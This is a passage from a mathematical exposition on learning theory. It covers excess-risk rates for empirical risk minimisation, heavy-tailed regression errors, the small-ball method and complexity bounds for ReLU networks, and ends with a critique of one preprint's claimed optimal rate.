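For classifiers, $p=2\rho$, so the integral diverges when $\rho>1$. The chaining bound for the ERM is then $n^{-1/(2\rho)}$. Han (2021), in *Set structured global empirical risk minimizers are rate optimal in general dimensions*, proved that ERM can still be optimal when $\rho>1$, including for classification. The example from regression does not carry over to classifiers, because it improves the fit by changing the function slightly at every sample point, and a classifier can only change its prediction completely or not at all.

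A small change to the chaining argument gives the better rate. If we stop the chain at empirical $L_2$ radius $\alpha$, we have to bound the signed average of what is left over. In general this is at most $\alpha$. But for differences of indicator functions, whose values are 0 and $\pm1$, the average absolute value equals the average square, so the remainder is at most $\alpha^2$. With entropy of order $\varepsilon^{-2\rho}$ the bound becomes

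$$\alpha^2+\frac{C}{\sqrt n}\,\alpha^{1-\rho},$$

and the best choice is $\alpha^2=n^{-1/(1+\rho)}$. (For smooth boundaries the same calculation works with brackets.) When $\rho=2$, as for a surface of bounded slope in three dimensions, the rate improves from $n^{-1/4}$ to $n^{-1/3}$.

The bump argument with a constant noise level $t$ shows that no method converges faster than $n^{-1/(1+\rho)}$. That argument uses Massart noise and the upper bound uses no noise condition, so for $\rho>1$ the rate is the same for every $q$ and the Mammen–Tsybakov formula no longer holds.

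An optimal rate can still be very slow. With ten input variables and a twice-differentiable decision boundary, $\rho=4.5$ and the rate is $n^{-0.18}$, which is about 0.08 at a million examples.

### Classes that are not convex

With squared loss, bounded functions and a convex class, the variance condition holds with exponent 1 without any assumption about label noise. Kanade, Rebeschini and Vaškevičius (2024) point out in *Exponential Tail Local Rademacher Complexity Risk Bounds Without the Bernstein Condition* that the localisation theory is largely limited to this setting, where the method also returns a member of the class.

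The condition can fail even when the class contains only the constant functions 0 and 1. Let $Y$ be 1 with probability $\tfrac12+1/(2\sqrt n)$ and 0 otherwise. Under squared error, the constant 1 is the better function and the constant 0 has excess risk $1/\sqrt n$. Their losses differ by 1 in absolute value at every example, with a sign that depends on the label, so the variance of the loss difference is close to 1. With probability about 16%, most of the sample labels are 0 and ERM chooses the constant 0. Any other method that must return 0 or 1 has the same difficulty, because it cannot reliably distinguish this distribution from the one with the labels swapped.

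Improper methods, which may return a function outside the class, avoid this. Audibert's star algorithm, described in *Localization, Uniform Convexity, and Star Aggregation* (Vijaykumar, 2021), finds the ERM $\hat f$ and then minimises the empirical risk again over all line segments joining $\hat f$ to members of the class. In the example, the segment contains every constant between 0 and 1, and the algorithm returns the sample mean. This is close to 1/2 and has risk of about 1/4, while both members of the class have risk of about 1/2.

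The improvement is rarely so large, but a general inequality holds. Let $\tilde f$ be the output, $f$ any member of the class, $R_n$ the empirical squared-error risk and $\|\cdot\|_n$ the $L_2$ norm on the sample. Then

$$R_n(f)-R_n(\tilde f)\ge\tfrac19\,\|f-\tilde f\|_n^2.$$

For the ERM in a convex class, the same inequality holds with 1 in place of 1/9. Vijaykumar's proof connects $\tilde f$ to $f$ by a path of at most three line segments, along which the empirical risk never falls below that of $\tilde f$. At least one segment covers at least a third of the total distance, and the curvature of the loss along it gives the factor $(1/3)^2$.

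Recall that the proof of the basic inequality dropped the empirical excess risk because it is never positive. For the star algorithm it is negative by at least $\tfrac19\|\tilde f-f^*\|_n^2$, where $f^*$ is now the best member of the class. If we keep this term and symmetrise, we obtain an offset Rademacher complexity, which for a class of differences $\mathcal G$ has the form

$$E\sup_{g\in\mathcal G}\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(\sigma_i\,g(Z_i)-c\,g(Z_i)^2\big).$$

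The subtracted square localises the bound without shells or a variance condition in the proof. Among $N$ functions of norm $b$, the largest signed average is about $b\sqrt{2\log N/n}$, and the offset subtracts $cb^2$. The difference is greatest at $b=\sqrt{\log N/(2c^2n)}$, where it equals $\log N/(2cn)$, so functions far from the best one cannot contribute. For 1,000 functions and 10,000 examples, $\log N/n$ is 0.0007 and $\sqrt{\log N/n}$ is 0.026. Zhivotovskiy and Hanneke's proof for VC classes uses the same kind of offset.

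Bounds of this type on the average excess risk don't always give bounds that hold with high probability. An improper method can have negative excess risk, as in the example, so its average can be low even if its excess risk is often high. According to Kanade and colleagues, this happens with exponential weighting, which averages all the functions and gives less weight to those with higher past loss. Its expected excess risk is optimal, but large deviations are too frequent. Their theorem gives high-probability bounds for any estimator that satisfies a geometric inequality like the one above, including the star algorithm on infinite classes and some methods that stop training early. They also note that ERM can be suboptimal even in bounded convex problems.

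These results depend on the curvature of the loss. The 0-1 loss has none, and its worst-case excess risk remains of order $n^{-1/2}$ even for improper methods. Surrogate losses may have the necessary curvature. For logistic regression with $k$ linear scores in $D$ dimensions and weight vectors of norm at most $B$, Vijaykumar proves that a regularised star algorithm has excess logistic risk of order $kD/n$, up to logarithmic factors that include logarithms of $B$. Standard procedures do not attain this rate. The excess risk is measured relative to the best linear scores, so a small excess risk gives a good classifier only if those scores are close to the true log-odds.

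## Heavy-tailed errors and the Lorentz L_{p,1} norm

Bousquet's inequality, like Talagrand's, applies only to functions with a bounded range. Differences of 0-1 losses satisfy this condition because they are always −1, 0 or 1. But in regression the squared error is unbounded if $Y$ is unbounded, and the logistic loss, a surrogate loss, is unbounded if the score is. Proofs for neural networks often clip the outputs to a fixed range, which bounds the logistic loss but not the squared error when $Y$ is unbounded.

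### One large observation

Suppose the errors in a regression problem are symmetric around zero and satisfy $P(|\xi|>t)=(1+t)^{-3}$. Their variance is 1, so the average of 10,000 of them has standard deviation 0.01. A single error larger than 1,000 in absolute value moves this average by more than 0.1, which is ten standard deviations, and a sample of 10,000 contains such an error with probability of about $10^{-5}$. A normal variable is that far from its mean with probability of about $10^{-23}$. The probability of a large deviation falls only as a power of its size, so no inequality with exponentially small failure probabilities can hold, even for a single function.

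To see how this affects least squares, let $Y_i=f_0(X_i)+\xi_i$, where the errors have mean zero and are independent of the inputs. The class $\mathcal F$ contains $f_0$ and its functions are bounded. The least-squares estimator $\hat f$ fits the sample at least as well as $f_0$ does, so $P_n(Y-\hat f)^2\le P_n\xi^2$. Expanding the square gives

$$P_n(\hat f-f_0)^2\le 2\,P_n\,\xi(\hat f-f_0).$$

The right-hand side is one value of a multiplier process, the family of sums $\sum_i\xi_i\,g(X_i)$ indexed by the functions $g=f-f_0$. If the errors $\xi_i$ were random signs, this would be the process used to define the Rademacher complexity. We need to know how much larger the process becomes when the errors are heavy-tailed.

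### The multiplier inequality

Han and Wellner (2018), in *Convergence Rates of Least Squares Regression Estimators with Heavy-Tailed Errors*, answer this by slicing the errors by size. Symmetrisation first replaces $\xi_i$ by $\sigma_i|\xi_i|$, where $\sigma_i$ is a random sign, and costs a factor of 2. Next, write each absolute value as an integral of indicators:

$$|\xi_i|=\int_0^\infty\mathbf 1\{|\xi_i|>t\}\,dt.$$

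Moving the integral outside the supremum can only increase the result, so

$$E\sup_g\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma_i|\xi_i|\,g(X_i)\Big|\le\int_0^\infty E\sup_g\Big|\sum_{i:\,|\xi_i|>t}\sigma_i\,g(X_i)\Big|\,dt.$$

At level $t$ only the observations with $|\xi_i|>t$ remain, on average $nP(|\xi|>t)$ of them. Since the errors are independent of the inputs, the remaining inputs are an ordinary random sample from $P$, only smaller. Suppose that the signed sum over $k$ observations has expected supremum at most $\psi(k)$, for some concave function $\psi$. By Jensen's inequality we can put the average number of observations into $\psi$, which gives the multiplier inequality

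$$E\sup_g\Big|\sum_{i=1}^n\xi_i\,g(X_i)\Big|\le2\int_0^\infty\psi\big(nP(|\xi|>t)\big)\,dt.$$

Han and Wellner's version has the constant 4 and also covers errors that depend on one another, provided that the functions have mean zero.

When the entropy integral converges, $\psi(k)$ is a constant times $\sqrt k$, and the right-hand side is a constant times

$$\sqrt n\int_0^\infty\sqrt{P(|\xi|>t)}\,dt.$$

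This integral is half the $L_{2,1}$ norm as defined for the noise condition. Han and Wellner omit the factor of 2, and from here on $\|\xi\|_{p,1}$ means $\int_0^\infty P(|\xi|>t)^{1/p}dt$. The errors with tail $(1+t)^{-3}$ have $\|\xi\|_{2,1}=2$, twice their standard deviation.

A finite variance does not guarantee a finite $L_{2,1}$ norm, as the earlier example $x^{-1/2}/(2-\log x)$ shows, but the integral defining the norm diverges very slowly in such cases. For example, if $P(|\xi|>t)=e^2/(t\log t)^2$ for $t\ge e$, and 1 for smaller $t$, the variance is about 22 and the norm is infinite. The integral is still only 9.9 up to $t=10^6$ and 17.5 up to $t=10^{100}$. Any finite moment of order above 2 makes the norm finite, so requiring a finite norm is only slightly stronger than requiring a finite variance.

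### The rate for least squares

The $L_2$ distance between $\hat f$ and $f_0$ is of order $\delta$ when the multiplier process over functions within $\delta$ of $f_0$ is of order $n\delta^2$. Let $\alpha$ be the $L_2$ entropy exponent of the class, written $p$ in the regression examples above, since $p$ now denotes the number of moments. With $k$ observations and random signs as multipliers, the critical distance is $\delta_k=k^{-1/(2+\alpha)}$, and the process has order $k\delta_k^2=k^{\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$.

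We need a bound over the neighbourhood of radius $\delta_n$, while only $k$ observations remain at level $t$. Han and Wellner enlarge the neighbourhood to the radius $\delta_k$ that suits $k$ observations, which can only increase the supremum. Then $\psi(k)$ is of order $k^{\alpha/(2+\alpha)}$, and the multiplier inequality gives

$$n^{\frac{\alpha}{2+\alpha}}\int_0^\infty P(|\xi|>t)^{\frac{\alpha}{2+\alpha}}\,dt.$$

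The integral is $\|\xi\|_{p,1}$ with $p=1+2/\alpha$. If it is finite, the multiplier process is of no larger order than with random signs, and least squares converges as fast as with normal errors. If the errors have fewer moments, so that the norm is finite only for a smaller $p$, the same argument works with the larger radius $\delta_k=k^{-1/2+1/(2p)}$, for which $k\delta_k^2=k^{1/p}$.

This proves Han and Wellner's theorem. For errors in $L_{p,1}$ with $p\ge1$, a bounded class and $0<\alpha<2$, the $L_2$ distance from $\hat f$ to $f_0$ is at most of order

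$$\max\big(n^{-\frac1{2+\alpha}},\;n^{-\frac12+\frac1{2p}}\big).$$

The mean squared error is the square of this distance. When $\alpha=1$ and $p=2$, the rate is $n^{-1/4}$ instead of $n^{-1/3}$, which is about 0.032 rather than 0.01 at a million observations. If the errors had three moments, in the $L_{3,1}$ sense, the rate would again be $n^{-1/3}$. The exponents for other cases are as follows.

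| Moments $p$ | $\alpha=1/2$ | $\alpha=1$ | $\alpha=3/2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3/2 | 0.17 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |
| Normal errors | 0.40 | 0.33 | 0.29 |

For simpler classes, the errors must have more finite moments for least squares to keep the rate it has under normal errors, since that rate is faster and heavy tails slow it more easily. Least squares still converges when the error variance is infinite, but slowly.

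### A false bump

An example shows how heavy tails slow least squares down. Let $X$ be uniform on $[0,1]$, let $f_0=0$, and let the errors have the tail $(1+t)^{-3}$. The class contains the zero function and the indicators of all intervals of length at least 0.0001. With a million observations, the largest positive error is typically about 90. An interval of the minimum length around it contains about 100 points. Predicting 1 instead of 0 on this interval changes the total squared error by

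$$\sum_{i}(1-2\xi_i)\approx100-180,$$

give or take 20 for the other 99 errors. Least squares therefore rejects the true function. Every other member of the class is at a distance of at least $\sqrt{0.0001}=0.01$ from it, which is $n^{-1/3}$, the rate in the theorem for $p=3$. With normal errors of the same variance, the largest of a million is only about 5, too small to have this effect.

Adding shorter intervals to the class would help here, because least squares would then isolate the single observation with a bump so narrow that it did almost no harm. Han and Wellner likewise exclude very short intervals from their examples.

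The calculation works for any $p>2$ if the tail is of order $t^{-p}$ and the minimum length is a small multiple of $n^{-1+1/p}$. The error is then of order $n^{-1/2+1/(2p)}$, with a probability that does not tend to zero. These classes have logarithmic entropy, so they satisfy the entropy condition for every $\alpha$. But they change with $n$, so the example does not rule out a faster rate for a fixed class.

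Han and Wellner describe their rate as unimprovable under the entropy condition alone, but their formal lower bound for least squares is narrower. It loses a factor of $\log^2 n$ and assumes that $p$ grows at least as fast as $\sqrt{\log n}$. For any fixed $\alpha$, $p$ then eventually exceeds the threshold $1+2/\alpha$, so the theorem does not directly cover a fixed number of moments below it. For fixed $p$, they prove that the multiplier process itself can reach order $n^{1/p}$.

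The slow rate is a weakness of least squares, not of the regression problem. Under the absolute loss, predicting 1 instead of 0 at the error of 90 reduces the loss by 1, the same as at an error of 2. Han and Wellner note that minimising the absolute loss gives the rate $n^{-1/(2+\alpha)}$ if the errors have median zero, a finite mean and a sufficiently smooth density.

Even when least squares has the optimal rate under heavy-tailed errors, large deviations remain more likely than under normal errors. For $p\ge2$, Han and Wellner bound the probability that the distance exceeds $D$ times the rate by a constant times $D^{-p}$.

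### Classes that cannot follow a single error

The bump was harmful because an indicator can jump to 1 while staying close to $f_0$ in $L_2$. If the functions have bounded slope, then in one dimension a difference of height $h$ extends over a width of order $h$, so its $L_2$ norm is at least of order $h^{3/2}$. Functions within $\delta$ of $f_0$ in $L_2$ are therefore within order $\delta^{2/3}$ of it at every input.

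Suppose least squares fits an error of size $M$ with a spike of height $h$. The spike reduces the squared error by about $2Mh$ at that point and increases it by order $nh^3$ at the surrounding points. The best height is of order $\sqrt{M/n}$, which gives an $L_2$ distance of order $(M/n)^{3/4}$. If the errors have about two finite moments, the largest is of order $\sqrt n$, and the distance is then of order $n^{-3/8}$, smaller than the $n^{-1/3}$ already due to the richness of the class.

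Han and Wellner (2018), in *Robustness of shape-restricted regression estimators*, turn this idea into a general theorem. They assume that the envelope of the functions within $\delta$ of $f_0$ has $L_2$ norm at most of order $\delta^s$, for some $s$ between 0 and 1. For VC-type classes and independent errors in $L_{2,1}$, least squares then converges at the rate $n^{-1/(2(2-s))}$. This ranges from $n^{-1/4}$ when the envelope does not shrink ($s=0$) to $n^{-1/2}$ when it shrinks in proportion to $\delta$ ($s=1$). For every $s>0$ they also construct a class, and errors with nearly two moments, for which least squares can improve on this rate by at most an arbitrarily small power of $n$.

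Non-decreasing functions have $\alpha=1$, so the general theorem requires $p=3$ for the rate $n^{-1/3}$, but least squares attains that rate even when the errors have only a finite variance. Near a constant function, the envelope is small, with $s=1$ up to logarithms, and the rate is close to $n^{-1/2}$.

### Errors that depend on the inputs

The slicing argument used independence when it treated the remaining inputs as an ordinary sample. If large errors occur mainly at unusual inputs, that step fails. Han and Wellner's counterexample is a straight line, $Y_i=aX_i+\xi_i$, with $\xi_i=\sigma_iX_i$ for random signs $\sigma_i$. The least-squares slope misses $a$ by

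$$\frac{\sum_i\sigma_iX_i^2}{\sum_iX_i^2}.$$

Suppose $P(|X|>t)$ is of order $t^{-2.2}$, so that $X$ and the errors have finite variance. The denominator is of order $n$, but $X^2$ has a tail of order $t^{-1.1}$, so the numerator is of order $n^{1/1.1}$. The error in the slope is then of order $n^{-0.09}$, which is about 0.28 at a million observations, compared with 0.001 for independent errors of the same variance. Moving the exponent from 2.2 towards 2 makes the rate as slow as we like. A modified construction gives arbitrarily slow rates even when the errors have more finite moments, so no moment condition on the errors alone can replace independence.

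*On Least Squares Estimation Under Heteroscedastic and Heavy-Tailed Errors* (Kuchibhotla and Patra, 2019) replaces it with a bound on the conditional variance, $E(\xi^2\mid X)\le\sigma^2$ at every input. The counterexample violates this condition because its conditional variance, $X^2$, is unbounded. Under the condition, brackets for the class give brackets for the multiplier process. If $l\le f-f_0\le u$, then $\xi(f-f_0)$ lies in a bracket of width $|\xi|(u-l)$, whose $L_2$ norm is at most $\sigma$ times that of $u-l$.

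For a bounded class about which we know only the bracketing entropy, their rate is $n^{-1/(\alpha+2p/(p-1))}$. With $\alpha=1$ and three moments this is $n^{-1/4}$, slower than the $n^{-1/3}$ for independent errors. Kuchibhotla and Patra leave open whether the loss is real or an artefact of the proof. With sup-norm entropy and envelopes of order $\delta^s$ at every input, they recover the rate $n^{-1/(2+\alpha)}$ if

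$$p\ge\frac{2+\alpha(1-s)}{s+\alpha(1-s)}.$$

When $s=0$, this is Han and Wellner's threshold $1+2/\alpha$. Functions of bounded slope on an interval have $\alpha=1$ and $s=2/3$, so 7/3 moments are enough instead of 3, even if the errors depend on the inputs.

Ding, Li and Xue (2025), in *New Empirical Process Tools and Their Applications to Robust Deep ReLU Networks*, extend these results to errors with infinite variance and to classes with a divergent entropy integral. For a fixed class with sup-norm entropy exponent $\alpha$ and any $p>1$, their bound on the distance is, up to logarithms and the approximation error,

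$$n^{-\min\left(\frac1{2+\alpha},\frac1{2\alpha}\right)}+n^{-1/\left(\frac{2-s}{1-1/p}+s\alpha\right)}.$$

At $s=0$ the second term is Han and Wellner's $n^{-1/2+1/(2p)}$. For bounded slopes and $p=2$, the second term is $n^{-0.3}$, which lies between the general theorem's $n^{-1/4}$ and the optimal $n^{-1/3}$. These are upper bounds, and the spike calculation suggests that the true loss for independent errors may be smaller. Ding and colleagues' method also covers losses other than squared error, because it does not treat the multiplier process separately.

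### The small-ball method

We still have to relate the left side of the least-squares inequality, the sample distance $P_n(\hat f-f_0)^2$, to the distance under $P$. For bounded functions, a concentration inequality does this in both directions. If a function $g$ has heavy tails, one huge value can make $P_ng^2$ far larger than $Pg^2$. *Learning without Concentration* (2014) starts from the observation that this overestimate is harmless, because we need only a lower bound on $P_ng^2$, such as half of $Pg^2$.

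Mendelson (2017), in *Extending the small-ball method*, states the condition that the original method uses. There must be constants $a,b>0$ such that every difference $g$ of functions in the class satisfies

$$P\big(|g|\ge a\|g\|_{L_2}\big)\ge b.$$

For a fixed $g$, about $bn$ sample points then have $g^2\ge a^2\|g\|_{L_2}^2$. By a Chernoff bound at least half that number do, except with probability $e^{-bn/8}$, and so

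$$P_ng^2\ge\tfrac12a^2b\,\|g\|_{L_2}^2.$$

The bound does not use the large values of $g$, so it needs no moment above the second. If $g$ is a linear function of mean-zero normal inputs, we can take $a=1/2$ and $b=0.61$. Making the bound uniform over the class requires a further argument with random signs. *Benign overfitting without concentration* (2021) uses the method to prove a lower bound on the smallest singular value of the design matrix in linear regression with heavy-tailed inputs.

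According to both Han and Wellner and Kuchibhotla and Patra, Mendelson's approach gives optimal rates with slightly more than two moments, even if the errors depend on the inputs, though Ding and colleagues list independence of errors and inputs among its assumptions. These rates don't contradict the threshold $1+2/\alpha$, because the hard examples violate the small-ball condition. The indicator of an interval of probability $r$ is nonzero only with probability $r$, so no fixed $b$ works for arbitrarily short intervals. Kuchibhotla and Patra point out that the condition also fails for Hölder, monotone and convex functions, which are standard classes in nonparametric regression. Mendelson's 2017 extension doesn't require the small-ball condition to hold uniformly, and covers bounded subsets of $L_p$ that satisfy a Bernstein condition.

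### Logistic loss with unbounded scores

In linear classification, the logistic and hinge losses are unbounded because the inputs, and therefore the scores, are unbounded. Nakakita (2025), in *Improved Generalization Bounds for Binary Linear Classification via Isoperimetry*, uses the fact that both losses change at most as fast as the score. If the weight vectors have norm at most $B$ and there is no intercept, the largest gap between risk and empirical risk over these weight vectors is a function of the sample with Lipschitz constant at most $B/\sqrt n$. For suitable input distributions, such a function concentrates around its mean like a normal variable.

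Let the inputs be normal with mean zero and identity covariance in $D$ dimensions, and let the labels follow a logistic model without intercept. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the largest gap exceeds its expectation by at most

$$B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(1/\delta)}n}.$$

The expectation is at most $2B\sqrt{D/n}$. For $D=100$, $B=1$, $n=10{,}000$ examples and a failure probability of 5%, the expectation is at most 0.2 and the random excess at most 0.024. Only the bound on the expectation depends on the dimension. Earlier inequalities for general unbounded processes had a constant factor in front of the expectation, or a failure probability that fell only polynomially.

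Nakakita also treats models with an intercept, where the label and the label-weighted input are no longer independent, but with larger constants. All these results require the input distribution, conditional on the label, to satisfy a Poincaré or log-Sobolev inequality, which implies exponential or Gaussian tails. They therefore cover unbounded losses but not heavy-tailed inputs. They also bound the gap over the entire set of weight vectors, without localisation, so the fluctuation term stays at order $n^{-1/2}$ however favourable the label noise is.

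## Excess-risk rates for classes of neural networks

A feed-forward ReLU network computes a score $f(x)$ in layers. Each layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix and adds a constant vector, and every layer except the last then replaces negative coordinates by zero. The entries of the matrices and constant vectors are the weights. We write $W$ for the number of weights, $L$ for the number of layers and $d$ for the number of inputs. The network predicts 1 where $f(x)$ is at least zero.

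Enlarging a network lowers its approximation error but raises its entropy, which increases the estimation error. Most of the rates below come from choosing the network size at which the two errors are equal.

### Counting the weights

The VC dimension of the class is at most of order $WL\log W$. To see why, we fix $n$ inputs and let the weights vary. Whether a first-layer unit is positive at a given input depends on the sign of a polynomial in the weights. Once we fix which units in the first $l-1$ layers are positive at which inputs, the same is true in layer $l$, where the polynomials have degree at most $l$. By a theorem of Warren, $K$ polynomials of degree at most $l$ in $V$ variables, with $K\ge V$, have at most $(CKl/V)^V$ sign patterns.

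Layer $l$ therefore multiplies the number of patterns by a factor whose logarithm is about the number of weights in the first $l$ layers, times a logarithmic term. Summing over the layers, the logarithm of the number of labellings is at most of order $WL\log(nW)$. Shattering $n$ points requires $2^n$ labellings, so $n$ is at most of order $WL\log W$. Ko and colleagues quote this bound together with a lower bound of order $WL\log(W/L)$, so the counting argument is nearly tight.

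For a surrogate loss, which changes gradually with the score, there is a more direct route through the sup norm. Suppose that all inputs lie in $[-1,1]$, that no layer has more than $p\ge d$ units, and that no weight exceeds $R\ge1$ in absolute value. If we move every weight by at most $t$, the score moves by at most $L(p+1)^LR^{L-1}t$ at every input. A grid of weights then gives a cover of the class with

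$$\log N(\varepsilon)\le W\log\Big\lceil\frac{L(p+1)^LR^L}{\varepsilon}\Big\rceil.$$

A network with 100 inputs, two hidden layers of 100 units and weights of at most 1 has 20,301 weights, and its entropy at $\varepsilon=0.01$ is at most about 397,000. With a million examples, this entropy bound divided by the sample size is about 0.4, before any other constants are included. The weight count does not reflect how large the weights are, and the bound is vacuous for a network with more weights than examples.

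### Measuring the weights

The alternative is to bound the size of the weights and leave their number free. Consider a network with one hidden layer and no added constants, $f(x)=\sum_ja_j\max(0,w_j\cdot x)$. Its path norm is $\sum_j|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_1$, where $\|w\|_1$ is the sum of the absolute values of the coordinates. If the path norm is at most $B$, then $f$ is $B$ times a weighted average of single units with $\|w\|_1=1$, each with a plus or minus sign. A signed average over the sample is linear in $f$, so single units attain the largest value. Removing the $\max(0,\cdot)$ costs a factor of 2, and what remains is a maximum over the $d$ coordinates:

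$$\mathfrak R_n\le2B\sqrt{\frac{2\log(2d)}n}.$$

The bound does not depend on the number of hidden units. With 100 inputs and a million examples, it is $0.0065B$.

To turn this into a bound on classification error, we need a continuous loss. The usual method counts a training example as an error unless its score has the right sign and an absolute value of at least $\gamma$. The complexity is then divided by $\gamma$, and in this example the bound is vacuous once $B/\gamma$ exceeds about 75.

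Repeating the argument layer by layer gives a bound for deeper networks. Let $B_l$ be the largest sum of absolute incoming weights of any unit in layer $l$. Each hidden layer costs another factor of 2, so the bound contains $2^{L-1}\prod_lB_l$. We can avoid most of the $2^{L-1}$ by bounding the expected exponential of the supremum and taking a logarithm at the end. The powers of 2 then appear inside the logarithm:

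$$\mathfrak R_n\le\Big(\prod_{l=1}^LB_l\Big)\sqrt{\frac{2\big((L-1)\log2+\log(2d)\big)}n}.$$

For ten layers, 100 inputs and a million examples, the factor multiplying $\prod_lB_l$ falls from 1.7 to 0.005.

The product remains, which is the main drawback of this approach. Suppose every layer has 1,000 units and the weights are random normal numbers with variance $2/1000$, a common way to start training. The absolute incoming weights of a unit then add up to about 36, and ten such layers give a product of order $10^{15}$. Spectral bounds instead use each layer's spectral norm, the largest factor by which its matrix can stretch a vector. Here each spectral norm is about 2.8, so the product is about 33,000. Spectral bounds also include a factor that compares a larger matrix norm with the spectral norm, and this factor is larger for matrices that stretch many directions at once.

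Bounding the norms alone also gives slow rates. From a network with path norm $B$ we can draw $m$ units at random, with probabilities proportional to $|a_j|\,\|w_j\|_1$, and average them after rescaling. The average has mean $f(x)$ and variance at most $B^2/m$, so for any distribution some network with $m$ units lies within $B/\sqrt m$ of $f$ in $L_2$. To cover the class at radius $\varepsilon$, it is therefore enough to cover networks with about $(B/\varepsilon)^2$ units, which gives an $L_2$ entropy exponent of about 2. At exponent 2 the entropy integral starts to diverge, and the best rate for squared error in regression is $n^{-1/2}$.

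*Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks* (2026) concerns functions of $d$ inputs whose Fourier transform has a finite moment of order $s$. The case $s=1$ is the classical Barron class. Deep networks learn these functions with squared $L_2$ error of order $n^{-(d+2s)/(2d+2s)}$ up to logarithms, which is the minimax rate. This rate corresponds to an entropy exponent of $2d/(d+2s)$, which is slightly below 2 in a fixed dimension. For ten inputs and $s=1$, the rate is about $n^{-0.55}$.

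### From logistic risk to classification error

A network trained with the logistic loss has a small logistic excess risk, and we need to convert it into 0-1 excess risk. Let $B$ now be the set of inputs where the network contradicts the Bayes classifier and $\eta\ne1/2$. A score of the wrong sign adds at least $(2\eta-1)^2/2$ to the expected logistic loss at that input. (At $\eta=0.9$ this is 0.32, against the exact minimum of 0.368.) Writing $\mathcal E_\phi$ for the logistic excess risk over the best of all functions, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

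$$\mathcal E(f)=E\big[|2\eta-1|\mathbf 1_B\big]\le\sqrt{P(B)}\,\sqrt{E\big[(2\eta-1)^2\mathbf 1_B\big]}\le\sqrt{2\,P(B)\,\mathcal E_\phi(f)}.$$

Since $P(B)\le1$, the 0-1 excess risk is at most $\sqrt{2\mathcal E_\phi}$. Under noise exponent $q$, the variance condition bounds $P(B)$ by $c\,\mathcal E(f)^{q/(q+1)}$, and solving for $\mathcal E(f)$ yields

$$\mathcal E(f)\le\big(2c\,\mathcal E_\phi(f)\big)^{\frac{1+q}{2+q}}.$$

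Ko and colleagues credit the version without a noise condition to Tong Zhang and the refinement to Bartlett, Jordan and McAuliffe. The exponent rises from 1/2 at $q=0$ through 2/3 at $q=1$ to 1 under Massart noise. Exact ties add nothing to either side, so their noise condition, which ignores ties, suffices for this step.

The 0-1 excess risk is at most the hinge excess risk for every distribution. This holds because the best expected hinge loss at an input is $1-|2\eta-1|$, and a score of the wrong sign has expected hinge loss at least 1.

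### Logistic loss and Barron functions

Ko and colleagues put these pieces together for networks with a fixed number of layers. They assume the following about the distribution:

- the noise exponent is $q$;
- $\eta$ stays between $c$ and $1-c$ for some $c>0$;
- the inputs lie in a bounded closed region, which finitely many patches cover;
- on each patch, $\eta$ belongs to the Barron approximation space, meaning that for every $m$ a network with one hidden layer of $m$ units comes within a constant times $m^{-1/2}$ of it at every input.

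The last condition contains no smoothness parameter, and the power of $m$ does not depend on the dimension.

**Approximation.** The log-odds $f^*=\log(\eta/(1-\eta))$ minimise the logistic risk. Because $\eta$ is bounded away from 0 and 1, the log-odds are a smooth function of $\eta$, so a small extra network can compute them from an approximation of $\eta$. Ko and colleagues join the patches with steep ramp functions and obtain a network with order $W$ weights that is within order $W^{-1/2}$ of $f^*$, except on a set of small probability. The logistic loss is 1-Lipschitz in the score, so the network's logistic excess risk is also at most of order $W^{-1/2}$.

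**Variance.** The scores are clipped to $[-M/2,M/2]$, an interval that must contain the log-odds. On it the logistic loss is strongly convex. Let $\tilde f$ be the best network in the class. If the class were convex, the midpoint of $f$ and $\tilde f$ could not beat $\tilde f$, and strong convexity would bound the distance between them. The midpoint of two networks is a larger network, however, and may lie outside the class. Its logistic risk is still no lower than the minimum over all functions, which is within the approximation error $\tau$ of the risk of $\tilde f$. The argument then gives

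$$E(f-\tilde f)^2\le8e^M\big(\mathcal E_\phi(f;\tilde f)+2\tau\big),$$

where $\mathcal E_\phi(f;\tilde f)$ is the logistic excess risk over $\tilde f$. The same bound holds for the squared difference of the losses. If $\eta$ lies between 0.1 and 0.9, then $e^M=81$ and the constant is 648. If $\eta$ can reach 0.01 and 0.99, it is about 78,000.

**Estimation.** With a fixed number of layers, the VC dimension is of order $W\log W$. The expected supremum over networks within squared distance $r$ of $\tilde f$ is then of order $\sqrt{Wr/n}$, and the critical radius is of order $W/n$, both up to logarithms.

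**Balance.** The two errors $W^{-1/2}$ and $W/n$ are equal when $W$ is of order $n^{2/3}$. The logistic excess risk is then of order $n^{-1/3}\log n$, and the comparison inequality gives a 0-1 excess risk of order

$$n^{-\frac{1+q}{3(2+q)}}$$

up to logarithms. For a million examples this means a network with about 10,000 weights. The rate ranges from $n^{-1/6}$ at $q=0$ to $n^{-1/3}$ under Massart noise.

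### Is that rate the best possible?

Ko and colleagues state that it is, up to a logarithm. Two steps in the September 2023 preprint by Ko and colleagues speak against this. (The journal version by Ko and colleagues appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Information Theory* in March 2026.)

The upper bound uses only the fact that the logistic loss changes no faster than the score. Near its minimum the expected loss is flat, so an error of size $e$ in the score costs at most $e^2/8$. An approximation error of order $W^{-1/2}$ in the score therefore costs only order $1/W$ in logistic risk, provided that the exceptional set also has probability of order $1/W$, which the construction allows. If we balance $1/W$ against $W/n$, we get $W$ of order $\sqrt n$, a logistic excess risk of order $n^{-1/2}$ and a 0-1 excess risk of order

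$$n^{-\frac{1+q}{2(2+q)}},$$

again up to logarithms. The rest of the proof is unchanged.

This rate is faster for every $q$. For $q>1$ it also beats $n^{-1/3}$, which the preprint gives as a limit no method can beat, so the two rates can't both be right for the same class.

The lower bound fails at a different point. It divides the inputs into $k^d$ cells and puts a bump of height $k^{-r}$ in $\eta$ on each, with a sign that the learner has to find out. With cell probability $w$ of order $k^{-qr-d}$, the bound is proportional to

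$$k^{-(1+q)r}\big(1-k^{-r}\sqrt{nw}\big).$$

The preprint sets $r=2d/(2+q)$ and $k$ of order $n^{1/(6d)}$. With these values, $k^{-r}\sqrt{nw}$ is of order $\sqrt n\,k^{-3d/2}=n^{1/4}$, so the bracket is negative for large $n$ and the bound is vacuous. The preprint's check drops a factor of 1/2 from an exponent, which makes the term look constant.

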